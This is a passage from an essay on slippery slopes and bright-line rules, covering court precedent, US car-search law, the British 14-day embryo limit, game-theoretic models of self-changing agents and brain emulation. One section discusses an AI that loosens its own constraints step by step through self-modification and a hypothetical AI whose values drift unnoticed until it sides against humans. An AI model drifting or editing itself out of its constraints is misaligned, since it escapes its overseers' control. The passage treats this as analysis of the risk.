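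Courts face a further problem because they feel bound to treat like cases alike. Suppose that four of nine justices would let states ban all insulting epithets. Two would allow bans only on racist, sexist and religious epithets or, failing that, would protect them all. The other three want to protect every epithet, but would rather let states ban them all than only some.

| Ban before the court | Existing law | Four justices | Two justices | Three justices | Result |
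|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigoted epithets only | protects all epithets | allow | allow | strike down | allowed, 6–3 |
| All epithets | already allows bans on bigoted ones | allow | strike down | allow | allowed, 7–2 |
| All epithets | protects all epithets | allow | strike down | strike down | struck down, 5–4 |

The two justices in the middle wanted a narrow exception and ended up with no protection. Five of the nine would still rather protect every epithet than none, but if even one of them feels bound by precedent, the court can't restore the protection. As a group, the justices have circular preferences like the self-torturer's, yet each justice's preferences are consistent. One person's past decisions can also become precedents, as Mary's exceptions do, although she can overrule herself more easily than a court can.

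### Vague words and the purpose of a rule

In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman (2003) focus more on the reasons people give for their decisions than on vote counts. They imagine cases ranked from 0, where a judge clearly should not act, to 1, where she clearly should. Judges treat two cases as alike if they are less than 0.1 apart. One judge acts in a case at 0.95, another follows that precedent at 0.90, and so on, until in the eighteenth case a judge acts at 0.10, where acting is plainly wrong. Each comparison with the previous case was fair, but the last case does not resemble the first. Words such as "coercion" make such slides easy, because nobody can say exactly where coercion begins.

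A numerical limit can stop gradual change in the law, at least for a while. Rizzo and Whitman suppose that a state allows the execution of murderers only if their IQ is above 70. Judges can apply that limit without comparing cases, but lawyers can argue for 69 instead and, if they succeed, for 68. Judges often have the power to change rules, so someone who can't get an exception may be able to get the rule changed.

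Whether the new rule seems reasonable depends on what people think the old one was for. Suppose a professor gives make-up exams only to students with a doctor's note, and a student asks for a make-up because her great-aunt has died. The rule should probably cover her if its only purpose is to excuse students with good reasons, but not if it is also meant to spare the professor from judging excuses. An accepted rule can therefore come under pressure when people change their minds about its purpose, even if its wording was clear.

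The risk is greater when judges hold different theories. An orange is like a banana because both are fruit, and a banana is like a cigar because both are long and thin, but that doesn't make an orange much like a cigar. Judges who respect one another's precedents can connect cases in the same way, even if none of them believes that the first and last are alike.

### How much should people fear the slope?

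With so many mechanisms to choose from, someone could argue against almost any reform. *Living on a Slippery Slope* (LaFollette, 2005) gives examples. In 1846, a Protestant preacher warned that if black Americans were freed, they might become governors and judges. In 1792, Thomas Taylor mocked Mary Wollstonecraft's case for the rights of women by arguing that animals would need rights next. LaFollette accepts that small changes can lead to large ones. He objects to the assumption that the large ones will be bad, since many people recognized that racism was wrong only after small changes had shaken their views.

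He also asks for evidence of each predicted slide. A counselor who tells an alcoholic not to have even one drink at an office party gives good advice if the client has tried "just one" before and ended up drinking heavily. The reason to refuse is then the client's history, and the slippery slope argument adds nothing. Without such a history, the same advice would be too cautious for most people.

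Volokh's mechanisms partly meet this demand, because each one gives people something to look for, such as a falling cost or a shrinking group of opponents. His percentages are invented, so they show that a slide is possible but not how often one happens. His main historical example is that governments in England, New York City and Australia confiscated guns after requiring owners to register them, but he admits that nobody can be sure registration helped cause this.

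### Crystals and mud

A worn line can also become sharp again. Carol Rose's 1988 article *Crystals and Mud in Property Law* describes how property law moves back and forth between clear rules ("crystals") and vague ones ("mud"). Mortgages are one of her examples. In early English law, a borrower transferred his land to the lender and got it back if he repaid on the agreed day. If he was one day late, he lost the land, even if it was worth far more than the debt.

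By the seventeenth century, the English court of Chancery was regularly letting late borrowers recover their land. Lenders then couldn't tell when the land was safely theirs, so the court began setting a final date after which the borrower lost the right to recover it. Later, many American states gave borrowers extra time even after that date. H2O's *Crystals and Mud in Property Law*, a chapter in a free online casebook, describes a general pattern in which judges and legislators stretch hard rules to protect debtors until people call for clear ones, which then gather exceptions of their own.

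Rose attributed the cycle partly to when people consider a rule. Strangers making a deal want to know exactly where they stand, but a judge who sees the deal after it has gone wrong is looking at somebody about to lose a farm over a late payment. Rizzo and Whitman describe the same pull toward making exceptions, which they trace to the philosopher David Hume. They add that judges care about their reputation for following precedent, so only a very compassionate judge will make the first exception, but each exception makes the next look more respectable.

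American law on car searches went through a similar cycle. Under the Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches, police usually need a warrant, but in *Chimel v. California* (1969) the Supreme Court confirmed that officers making an arrest may search the area within the suspect's reach, where he might grab a weapon or destroy evidence. Lower courts couldn't agree on how this applied to someone arrested in a car.

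In *New York v. Belton* (1981), the Supreme Court ruled that officers who arrest someone in a car may search the whole passenger compartment and everything in it, reasoning that officers needed a rule simple enough to apply at the roadside. A state trooper had stopped four men for speeding, smelled marijuana, ordered them out of the car, and then found cocaine in a jacket on the back seat. Justice William Brennan objected that the men could no longer reach the jacket, and asked whether officers could still search the car half an hour or three hours later.

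Over the next two decades, many lower courts upheld searches that officers made after locking a handcuffed suspect in a patrol car. In *Thornton v. United States* (2004), the Supreme Court extended the rule to a man who had parked and got out before the officer reached him. In *Arizona v. Gant* (2009), Tucson police had arrested Rodney Gant for driving with a suspended license, handcuffed him and shut him in a patrol car before they searched his car and found cocaine. When a lawyer asked one of the officers why they had searched it, he answered, "Because the law says we can do it."

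The Court held, five to four, that officers may search a car after an arrest only if the suspect could still reach into it, or if they have reason to believe it contains evidence of the crime they arrested him for. Neither condition was met in Gant's case. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought the Court had in effect overruled *Belton*, which police had relied on for 28 years.

The *Belton* rule gave permission, and it eroded because courts stretched that permission to cases where the reason for it was absent, not because they made exceptions. A majority eventually went back to the reason. The new test fits that reason better, but officers must judge what it is reasonable to believe, which may in time create a demand for another simple rule.

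### Fourteen days

For more than thirty years, British law has forbidden scientists to grow a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days, or past the appearance of the primitive streak if that comes sooner. The primitive streak is a line of cells that marks the future axis of the body.

The 14-day limit came from a committee that the British government set up in 1982, four years after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization. The committee, led by the philosopher Mary Warnock, reported in 1984. Its members disagreed about what an early embryo was, but they needed a limit that the law could enforce. The primitive streak usually appears at about 14 or 15 days. Before then, the embryo has no trace of a nervous system and can still split into twins, which makes it hard to regard as one individual. Warnock admitted that the exact number was partly arbitrary. According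 to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, she also said that it had not come "out of a hat" and had the advantage that "everyone can count up to 14."

Veitch's *U.K. Embryo Research Law Is Now in Embryo* reported before the debate that ministers were letting members of Parliament choose between strict limits on embryo research and what amounted to a ban. In 1990 the House of Commons chose limits by 364 votes to 193. The fixed age limit probably helped, because it let people accept research on very early embryos without fearing that they were also accepting research on older ones. Volokh says constitutional rights have the same effect. For instance, someone who supports registering guns but not banning them can vote for registration more safely if the constitution rules out a ban.

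For the next 25 years, the limit hardly affected scientists' work, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a dish for much more than a week. Canada, Australia and several other countries adopted the same limit. When Parliament revised the law in 2008, it permitted research on embryos that combined human and animal material, but applied the 14-day limit to them too.

In May 2016, teams led by Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz in Cambridge and Ali Brivanlou in New York reported that they had grown human embryos for 12 to 13 days. They stopped because of the 14-day limit on embryo research. That same month, three ethics and policy specialists called in the journal *Nature* for a review of the rule.

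Many laboratories follow the guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research. The 2016 version still prohibited growing embryos past 14 days. In 2021 the society removed this prohibition and asked scientific academies, funders and regulators to lead public discussions. If the public in a country supported longer studies and the law allowed them, a specialist committee could decide whether a particular project needed more time. The society set no new maximum, so it replaced a bright-line rule with a standard.

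Meanwhile, some research had moved outside the rule. In 2023, Jacob Hanna's team in Israel used stem cells, without an egg or sperm, to grow structures that closely resembled a 14-day embryo. Most laws on embryos were not written with such models in mind. In 2025 the society recommended committee review and a planned end point for every three-dimensional model. It also ruled out growing models until they might be able to survive, but it did not bring back the 14-day limit for embryos themselves.

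In 2024 Britain's fertility regulator, the HFEA, recommended that Parliament replace the 14-day limit on embryo research with another fixed limit, 28 days. Researchers hope to learn more about miscarriage and disorders that begin in those two extra weeks, which they can hardly study now. PET, a charity that campaigns on fertility and genetics, says the current limit also deters scientists from projects that even come close to day 14. Briefly's *Human embryo research*, a digest of the case for 28 days, points out that the new limit would have a visible marker too, because the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord closes at about that time, before neurons and sensation have developed.

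Only Parliament can change the limit, and it has not done so. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, has been reviewing the rule and consulting the public. Participants in an earlier consultation favored a longer limit but worried that it would lead to the genetic engineering of humans (BBC Science Focus, *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension*). France put a 14-day limit into law in 2021, and *Embryo research and stem cells in France* (Willows, 2026) discusses what the next revision of its bioethics law might change.

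Some of this looks like erosion. The biological facts behind the limit haven't changed since 1984. The primitive streak appears at the same time, and an embryo can't split into twins any later. Calls to move the limit came as soon as scientists had learned to keep embryos alive long enough for it to get in their way. Earlier research had also made the next step easier, as the first cameras did in Volokh's example, because a laboratory that can keep an embryo alive for 13 days is better placed to try for 15.

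But the researchers who could have crossed the line stopped short of it, and nobody has asked to extend the limit one day at a time. The British 14-day limit has not changed after ten years of open argument. The case for 28 days also rests partly on benefits that the Warnock committee could not have weighed in detail, because nobody knew how to do the research. Whether those benefits should count depends on what the limit was for, as with the professor's rule about exams. If it marks the point at which an individual begins, they are irrelevant. If it was a compromise between respect for embryos and the value of research, they matter a great deal. The committee considered both, so each side can appeal to it.

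British law has therefore kept its line so far. A move to 28 days after such a debate would revise the line rather than wear it down, since Parliament would still have a clear place to stop. The society's 2021 change was also open and reasoned, but it did wear the line down, because a committee that judges each project separately has no obvious place to stop.

Even so, Parliament would find the new limit harder to defend. Warnock argued in 2017 that only a fixed obstacle can block a slippery slope. In 1990, people uneasy about embryo research could believe that the 14-day limit would last. If Parliament moves the limit soon after laboratories reach it, people with the same unease will have reason to expect another move when laboratories reach 28 days. Their best protection would be a reason for stopping at 28 days, such as the first signs of sensation, that will be just as strong when scientists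 can grow embryos for longer.

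## Can a fence hold when each step changes its guardian's values?

Each pill makes Gandhi care less about killing, so by the time he has to enforce his limit of five pills, he cares less about killing than he did when he set it. Members of the British Parliament won't care less about embryos at their next vote on the embryo limit simply because they have the power to move it.

*Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* works out how far a constraint can loosen in a Schelling shift, where the limit moves at every step. An agent wants to loosen one of its constraints to improve its performance. It is certain that it would still obey the constraint perfectly at 95% of the present level, so it stops there. The next version reasons the same way and settles on 95% of its own level, which is 90.25% of the original. After fourteen cuts, about 49% is left. Each Gandhi in *Schelling fences on slippery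 slopes* gives up five percentage points, so twenty rounds take him to 0, while the agent's constraint keeps shrinking but never reaches 0.

Whether a limit can survive this depends on what each self expects the later ones to do.

### Gandhi as a series of men

Suppose each Gandhi judges the future by how far he will finally fall below his present level, and values a final drop of d points at 10d − d². The 10d is the money, at 10 units per million dollars. The d² is the harm he sees in becoming more willing to kill, which grows faster than the money.

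| Final drop | Money | Harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 5 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 9 | 90 | 81 | 9 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 11 | 110 | 121 | −11 |
| 20 | 200 | 400 | −200 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | −9,000 |

Gandhi would most like to fall five points and stop. Falling ten is no better than staying where he is, and falling further is worse. Every later Gandhi uses the same formula but counts from his own level. Each decides about one pill at a time and refuses it if he doesn't care either way.

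If every Gandhi expects to stop five points below his own level, each takes the pill, expecting to gain 25 by the time he stops, and they end at 0. The first Gandhi would value that outcome at −9,000. His oath to stop at 95 makes no difference, because the Gandhi at 95 thinks he can stop at 90 and expects to gain 25 by breaking it.

Suppose each Gandhi correctly foresees what the later ones will do, and all of them know the pills stop working at 0. The man at 1 takes the pill, because a drop of one point is worth 9 to him. The man at 2 knows this, so he expects the pill to lead to a drop of two points. That is worth 16 to him, so he takes it too. Everyone up to 9 takes it for the same reason. The man at 10 would also end up at 0, but a drop of ten points is worth nothing to him, so he refuses.

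The man at 11 can therefore take one pill and be sure of stopping at 10, so he takes it, and the pattern repeats. The next men to refuse are at 20, 30, and so on up to 100. The first Gandhi would love to take five pills, but he takes none because he knows that the man at 95 wouldn't stop there. The man at 95 wants to drop to 90, and he can count on the man at 90 to refuse.

In this example, a Gandhi stops only where the next line that will hold is at least ten points lower. He stays at his line because of what would follow if he crossed it, so a reliable second line close behind the first makes the first useless. A smoker who tells himself that he could always limit himself to two cigarettes a day if he lapsed may be undermining his first line in the same way, though Ainslie's smoker could also fail because he has no confidence in any line.

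### Plans that a person will actually follow

*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) describes this kind of reasoning in a man who plans his spending over a period and remains free to revise the plan. Unless he discounts the future at a constant rate, he will generally abandon the plan, even if his income and tastes turn out as he expected. By then, Strotz wrote, "he is a different person" whose discounting starts from a later date. If he doesn't notice the pattern, he becomes a spendthrift.

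A man who notices that he will later abandon his plan can precommit, as Gandhi does when he gives his valuables to a friend. Strotz thought people would do this much more often if they could be sure of their future tastes and opportunities. Or he can follow what Strotz called the strategy of consistent planning and look for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow." Gandhi would most like to stop at 95, but he won't follow that plan when the lines are the multiples of ten. He can only choose among stopping at 100, 90, 80 and so on, which are worth 0, 0, −200 and less, so he stays at 100.

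Strotz compared the person over time to a family of brothers. The eldest decides how to divide the income from an estate and cares about all the brothers, though not equally. Each year the eldest dies and the next brother, who has different favorites, takes over. The brother in charge can put the money in an irrevocable trust or give extra to the brothers he prefers. Gandhi could do something like the latter by giving away each million the day he receives it, before a later Gandhi can spend it differently. This would protect the charity but not the people he might later kill.

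The same method works for Strotz's selves, which differ mainly in when they live, and for Gandhi's, which differ in what they care about. It works for both because a planner needs to know only what his later selves will do, not why.

Political arrangements can last for a similar reason. *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, 2012) describes an elite that rules through an absolute monarchy. The elite would prefer a constitutional monarchy, but that would give the middle class enough power to bring in full democracy, which the elite likes least. If the elite looks far enough ahead, it keeps the absolute monarchy. The constitutional monarchy corresponds to Gandhi's 95, because the people in charge would like it best if it would last. In this example, nobody's values change, and power passes to people who already had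 different ones.

### Where the slope ends

Gandhi's lines depend on where the slope ends. If the pills stop working at 5 instead of 0, the same reasoning puts the lines at 15, 25 and so on up to 95. The first Gandhi then takes exactly the five pills he wanted because the end of the slope has moved, although no Gandhi will ever reach it.

Often nobody knows where a slope ends. The pills might keep working past 0 and make Gandhi eager to kill. Without a known endpoint to reason back from, more than one set of stopping points is possible. Lines at 95, 85, 75 and so on support one another, because the Gandhi at each line refuses to fall ten points to the next. Lines at 100, 90, 80 and so on work equally well. But Gandhi must stop somewhere, because any version of him who expected to fall forever would refuse the next pill.

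Economists have found the same thing in a model of saving. Krusell and Smith (1999), in *Consumption-Savings Decisions with Quasi-Geometric Discounting*, studied a consumer who gives extra weight to the present and correctly predicts what his later selves will do. Because his life has no last period, his wealth can settle anywhere in a range, depending on what each self expects of the next. In a 2001 version of the paper, they noted that the outcome is definite when the time horizon is finite.

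Their solutions work through sudden jumps in behavior. The consumer's wealth rises in steps towards its final level. If he saves even slightly less than the next step requires, his next self will save a whole step less, and everything after that will run one step behind. The next self is indifferent between the two steps, but the present self minds the delay, so he has a reason to save the full amount. The jump therefore deters him from saving too little, as an outside penalty would.

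Where the theory allows several sets of lines, a focal point can determine which one holds. The first Gandhi prefers the set that starts at 95, which is worth 25 to him, to the one that starts at 100, which is worth nothing. The Gandhi at 95 prefers the set that includes 90, for the same reason. An oath to stop at 95 gives him no new motive, but it can settle which lines all the later Gandhis expect.

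If the man at 95 can replace that oath with one of his own, so can the man at 90, and the man at 95 has no reason to think he would get only the five-point drop he wants. The first oath has an advantage over any later one because it came first. But round numbers are just as easy for everyone to recognize, and 100 and 90 are rounder than 95. The arithmetic doesn't determine whether the Gandhis would find the first oath or the round numbers more conspicuous, and if they disagree, they lose the shared expectations that both sets of lines depend on.

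### When past use changes what a person wants

The closest published model to Gandhi's case is *Addiction and Bright-line Rules* (Dong, 2025), which describes a drug user. The effects of her past use build up and fade with time. The stronger they are, the more she wants the next dose and the worse off she is. Like a smoker with the problem Ainslie or Bénabou and Tirole describe, she also gives too much weight to the present. She knows this and foresees what her later selves will do.

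A bright line in this model is a level of built-up use. A consumer who starts below it can stay there, and her use remains low as long as she doesn't go above it. If she goes even slightly above it, each later self takes a little more, until she settles into heavy use. Dong shows that if the consumer cares enough about the long run, she needs such a line to avoid excessive use. Without one, she ends up using too much even if she starts with no built-up use, because she sees that her later selves will use too much whatever she does today.

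The line can be good for all of her selves, not only the one who first adopts it. Dong finds that, under some conditions, every self is at least as well off with a line as without one, provided that she starts near or above it. The same is true of a Gandhi who stops at 95, because the only versions of him that ever exist are those between 100 and 95, and all of them would rather stop there than slide to 0.

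Dong also shows why such a line can be fragile. Suppose a drinker allows herself a little and strictly prefers to stay at her limit. If she once drank slightly more, her next self would cut back, so she would have no reason to fear a slip. The threat that a slip will have lasting effects is believable only if she is exactly indifferent between staying at the limit and giving it up, and then any unexpected craving, however small, is enough to push her over. If her limit is zero, she can strictly prefer to stay sober, because no later self can take back a first drink. A small enough shock generally won't change that preference. Dong suggests that this may be why most addiction programs insist on abstinence.

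Gandhi's lines look fragile too. At 90 he is indifferent to falling to 80, so a surprise bonus of $100,000 for one pill would tempt him to take it, and he would end up at 80. But this fragility comes partly from assuming that Gandhi refuses a pill when he is indifferent. If he takes it instead, the lines are eleven points apart, at 99, 88 and so on. Gandhi at 100 then takes one pill, and at 99 he refuses the next unless he is offered more than $1.1 million above the usual price. His line can have this margin because a pill, like a first drink, can't be undone.

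Someone who has already gone too far may also be unable to hold a line. Dong's consumer can't use one to escape heavy use until treatment has reduced what has built up. *Poverty and Self-Control* (Bernheim, Ray and Yeltekin, 2013) finds a similar threshold for savings. No personal rule can stop a person whose assets fall below it from spending as much as she can, while someone with enough assets can keep a rule that makes her steadily richer. With the pills ending at 0, a Gandhi at 9 is like the poor saver. He is too close to 0 for it to frighten him, so he has no reason to stop before he reaches it.

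### Choosing the whole slope at once

Another reply is that Gandhi should decide about all the pills together. He can see that the first pill leads to the second and the second to the third, so his choice is between taking all of them, which comes to −9,000, and taking none, which comes to 0. He therefore refuses the first pill.

The connection between the steps is stronger for Gandhi than for Ainslie's smoker. Smoking today is mainly a sign that the smoker will smoke tomorrow, whereas the first pill changes the values Gandhi will use to decide about the second. Gandhi can therefore take the whole slope into account without an unusual theory of choice, just by counting all the consequences of the first pill.

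But Gandhi's successors can reason too. If the man at 99 would also see the whole slope and refuse, the first Gandhi can safely take one pill, keep the million dollars and stop at 99. Likewise, if the man at 98 would refuse, the man at 99 can safely take another pill. The argument for taking none works only if Gandhi believes he is wiser than the men he would become. If they are all equally wise, each has to ask where the next will stop, so they again have a reason to draw a line.

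Gandhi could instead choose one plan, such as "take pills down to 95 and then refuse", and expect all his later selves to carry it out. This is resolute choice, and it would bring him the full 25. But at 95 he could use the same method to make a new plan for himself and his successors, and that plan would end at 90. He will keep the first plan only if he accepts that his earlier self had the right to choose for both of them. If he was stubborn about his plans at 100, he could be just as stubborn at 95 and keep the first plan, because the pills in Alexander's story reduce only his reluctance to kill.

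### How far ahead a Gandhi has to see

A little foresight doesn't help Gandhi much. Suppose each successive Gandhi can see nine pills ahead and assumes he will stop there. The worst outcome he can imagine is a drop of nine points, which is worth 9 to him, so he always takes the pill. He has to see at least ten pills ahead to find a reason to refuse.

He also has to know which of his successors will fail to stop at a line. Suppose that the lines are at the multiples of ten and that the man at 90 can't see ahead at all. If nobody expects this, the first Gandhi stays at 100, but anyone who started at 95 would go past 90 and end at 80. If everybody expects it, the lines move. The man at 91 knows that one more pill would lead to 80, so he refuses it, and the first Gandhi can take nine pills and stop at 91. A weak successor does less harm if the earlier men know about him, and he can even make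 the line above him firmer.

In practice, such predictions would be hard to make. The 2018 post points out that a self-improving agent would have to predict how a change will affect a smarter version of itself's willingness to make further changes. The effect might not appear until ten versions later. A reader of *Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* objected that almost any AI would want to avoid value drift, so its own interests would solve the problem. The post's author replied that an AI about as intelligent as a human might still wrongly believe that a small adjustment was safe. The Gandhis who slide to the bottom support this reply, since each of them wants to avoid the bottom and thinks he will. An agent might also be able to edit its own foresight, which would make the problem worse.

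### Gandhis who differ in tolerance

The Gandhis also probably differ in how large a drop they would tolerate. A man who has taken fifty pills probably minds losing another ten points less than the first Gandhi did. Or he might tolerate losing a fixed share of his remaining reluctance, like the agent in the 2018 post. The table shows where the lines fall if the bottom is at 0 and all the men foresee what the others will do.

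| Drop at which a pill stops being worth taking | Highest lines | Where the first Gandhi stops |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points for everyone | 100, 90, 80, 70 | 100 |
| A tenth of the man's own level | 93, 83, 74, 66 | 93 |
| 10 points at 100, 20 at 50, 40 at 25 | 91, 80, 67, 52 | 91 |

The first Gandhi's refusal of every pill was thus something of an accident of giving every man the same tolerance and putting the bottom at a round number. But all three cases have lines, so a fence doesn't require Gandhi's values to stay fixed. In the last case, the men become more tolerant as they go down, and crossing each lower line leads to a longer fall. A man who crosses the line at 91 falls eleven points, and one who crosses the line at 52 falls twenty. A man who crosses the lowest line, at 32, goes all the way to 0.

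Suppose, as an extreme case, that nobody below 55 objects to killing at all, while everyone from 55 up has the original tolerance. The man at 55 refuses the next pill because he foresees that his successors would keep taking pills to the bottom, an outcome he values at −2,475. His refusal puts the lines above him at 65, 75, 85 and 95, so the first Gandhi can stop after exactly the five pills he wanted.

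These lines are hard to find, though. To arrive at 93, Gandhi has to work upwards from the bottom, one line at a time, and know how much each later Gandhi would tolerate. If he is wrong about the Gandhi at 20, he may put every higher line in the wrong place. A later Gandhi would also see nothing special about 93 that marked it as a limit. People who can't do such calculations about themselves have more reason to rely on a conspicuous line, but they have to hope that the fall beyond it looks bad enough to keep them from crossing it.

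### Steps that nobody notices

All of these Gandhis know their own level exactly. Suppose instead that each time a man at a line is offered a pill, there is a 1% chance that he mistakenly thinks he is still one point above the line. He then takes the pill, and his later selves continue to the next line. The chance that he is still at his line after 100 offers is about 37%. If the offers keep coming, he stays at each line for about 100 offers on average, and he eventually reaches the bottom without ever deciding to go there.

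Gandhi could avoid this by counting pills instead of judging how he feels about killing. He could write down each pill or ask a friend to keep count, and his later self could check the number even if he no longer saw why it mattered.

Some changes of values involve nothing that can be counted. The 2018 post warns that an agent's values might shift in ways that no human word describes, and that its behavior might not change for a long time. In one of the post's examples, an AI that cares about human well-being gradually gives more weight to intelligence as the thing that makes humans special, until it cares about whichever species on Earth is the most intelligent. Humans are still that species, so nobody notices until smarter aliens invade and the AI takes their side. The AI would not have crossed a fence around its behavior before then.

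If the agent changes only by editing itself, a fence around the edits themselves would be easier to monitor. According to the post, a ban on altering the same value twice in a row may not be enough, since the effect of one edit may appear many versions later. A limit on the total number of edits would at least make violations clear, but it would block harmless edits along with dangerous ones and count a large change of values as a single edit.

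## Which parts of a personal rule could a brain emulation edit?

A limit on editing a brain emulation would block fewer harmless edits if it covered only the parts of the mind that its personal rules depend on. Nobody can yet say where those parts are in a brain, and no emulated person exists to experiment on. But theories of how ordinary people keep rules suggest what the parts are and what changing them would do.

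*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation, which only has to match a brain's outputs. A language model trained on a woman's diary might write just as she does, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would reproduce the processes in her brain that store the memory, so it would either remember or know that it didn't. Similarly, the language model might write "I never smoke" without containing anything that keeps her from smoking.

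### How far the work has got

The most complete work is on small animals. An international team has mapped every neuron in a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* puts the total at 166,000 neurons.

A brain map is not yet a working model. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a simplified model of about 140,000 fly neurons that steers a simulated body towards food, stopping on the way to clean its antennae. Many people took this for an uploaded fly. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that the body model already contained the routines for walking and grooming, and that the brain model only switched them on. Eon's account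 acknowledges that learning and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. Without these, the model has no temptations for a personal rule to guard against and no memory of past lapses.

Emulating a human brain is much further off. The largest piece anyone has mapped down to single connections is about a cubic millimetre, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. A whole brain has about 86 billion neurons. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* calls mapping all of their connections far beyond what is technically and economically feasible. Current "digital twins" of human brains are much coarser. Zhang (2026), in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, reports on a set of nearly 7,000, each dividing the brain into just 90 regions. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of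 human* (2026) describes a plan to train an AI model on 14,000 hours of brain imaging from about 100 people, but such imaging can't pick out single neurons.

The Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, thinks emulation of a human brain is probably a few decades away. AI already does much of the neuron tracing, so progress in AI could shorten the wait.

### Easy to change, hard to change cleanly

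An emulation would be much easier to alter than a living brain. A drug reaches many parts of the brain at once, and a surgeon can't put back what she has cut. With an emulation, someone could change the strength of a single connection, run the result for a day, and go back to a saved copy if it went badly. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes people scanning their brains, loading them into a computer and then enhancing them. The forum essay *3. Uploading* predicts that at least minor upgrades would be possible, but leaves open whether larger ones would be very hard. One reader suggested that a laboratory able to read and rewrite every part of an emulation could learn by experiment how to change it.

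But someone who can change every part of an emulation may still not know which parts to change. The roundworm has only 302 neurons, and scientists published a map of their wiring in 1986, but models of the worm still reproduce only some of its behavior. Zanichelli and colleagues call working out what a brain does from its structure an unsolved problem. A smoker's craving would be somewhere in her emulation, but probably spread over many connections that also do other things.

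One change to the brain can affect several abilities. Doctors treat the movement problems of Parkinson's disease with drugs that imitate the brain chemical dopamine, and some patients who take them seem to lose part of their self-control. In 2010, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues reported on more than 3,000 patients with the disease. About 17% of those taking such a drug had a problem like compulsive gambling, shopping or eating, compared with 7% of the others.

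Dopamine also affects thinking. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, mention a gene whose protein breaks down dopamine in the front of the brain, a common variant of which is associated with better working memory. An emulation that raised its dopamine to improve its working memory might therefore also want things more. Geneticists have linked hundreds of places in the human genome to intelligence, each with a tiny effect, but Linssen and Koene warn that small changes to an emulation could interact strongly.

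Some writers argue that nobody could make an emulation much more intelligent without also changing its preferences, because no one knows which features of a brain make up its preferences and so no one could check that an upgrade had left them unchanged. An emulation whose preferences had shifted would also have no reason to shift them back. Opponents reply that people's preferences have always changed as they learned more, and that few people regret this. The reply is fair for changes that a person would welcome on reflection, but an accidental side effect of an edit may not be one.

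### Seven parts of a rule

All the claims below about emulations are inferred from theories about ordinary people, mainly those of Ainslie and of Bénabou and Tirole. The amounts come from the earlier invented examples of the worker, the smoker and Gandhi. The table also treats each part as if someone could change it without changing the others, but the evidence from Parkinson's patients gives some reason to doubt this.

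| Part of the mind | Edit that helps | Edit that harms |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of a temptation | Weaken it: the rule becomes unnecessary | Strengthen it: the rule may fail |
| Discount curve | Flatten it: many rules become unnecessary | Steepen it: most rules fail |
| Memory of lapses | Record every act: the rule changes little | Erase lapses: the rule is disabled |
| Confidence in one's will | Raise it moderately: the rule is strengthened | Make it very high or very low: the rule is disabled |
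| Idea of what counts as a lapse | Widen it: the rule is strengthened | Narrow it: the rule is disabled without a breach |
| Foresight about later selves | Lengthen it: the rule is usually strengthened | Shorten it: the rule is disabled |
| Rule-following disposition | Strengthen it: every rule is strengthened, even a foolish one | Weaken it: every rule is weakened |

### Wanting less and waiting longer

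The smoker's craving counts 3 against holding out, but it feels like 7.5 if her will is weak. Holding out gains her 6. If she cut the craving by just over a fifth, to below 2.4, it would feel like less than 6, and she would hold out without her rule, even with a weak will and no later days to consider. Jane could remove her liking for meat in the same way, and her rule would then no longer change any of her choices.

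An edit that weakens temptation doesn't suit Gandhi, because he wants the million dollars for charity. To want the money less, he would have to care less about the people it would help, which is also a change of values.

The worker discounts hyperbolically, so $1,000 a year away is worth only $477 to her, and she takes the immediate $500 instead. If she lowered her discount rate k from 0.003 to 0.0027, the larger bonus would be worth $504, and she would wait for it without a rule. But she would still need a rule if the immediate bonus were $600, because she would plan to wait for the $1,000 and then change her mind about six months before the $600 became available.

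She could get rid of all such reversals by giving herself an exponential discount curve. But if she still valued the $1,000 less than the $500 under the new curve, the only reason she wouldn't need a rule would be that she had lost the wish it protected.

Patience doesn't help Gandhi either, since his successors can slide to 0 without discounting the future at all. *Technology will destroy human nature* discusses a worry that technology might give people perfect knowledge of how to pursue their desires and the willpower to do so. Such a person would have little use for rules against temptation, but if edits changed her desires, she would pursue the new ones just as efficiently.

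### Perfect records

The smoker in Bénabou and Tirole's model can't remember how strong her craving was, so she treats a day without cigarettes as evidence of a strong will. An emulation could log the strength of its cravings. This would take only a few numbers a day, far less storage than recording everything in the brain, but somebody would need to know where in the emulation to read them.

The table gives the value of the smoker's weekend, judged in advance, if she starts it 50% sure that her will is strong. With ordinary memory, she has a 90% chance of remembering a lapse.

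| What she has to go on by Sunday | Strong will | Weak will | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary memory | 21.2 | 16.2 | 18.7 |
| A log of every cigarette | 20.8 | 16.3 | 18.5 |
| A log of every cigarette and every craving | 22.0 | 14.0 | 18.0 |
| A memory she can edit without leaving a trace | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

A log of cigarettes changes little by itself. A weak-willed smoker who keeps one holds out on Saturday slightly more often, as she would with a diary. But because she can no longer forget a lapse, she tries slightly less often on Sunday.

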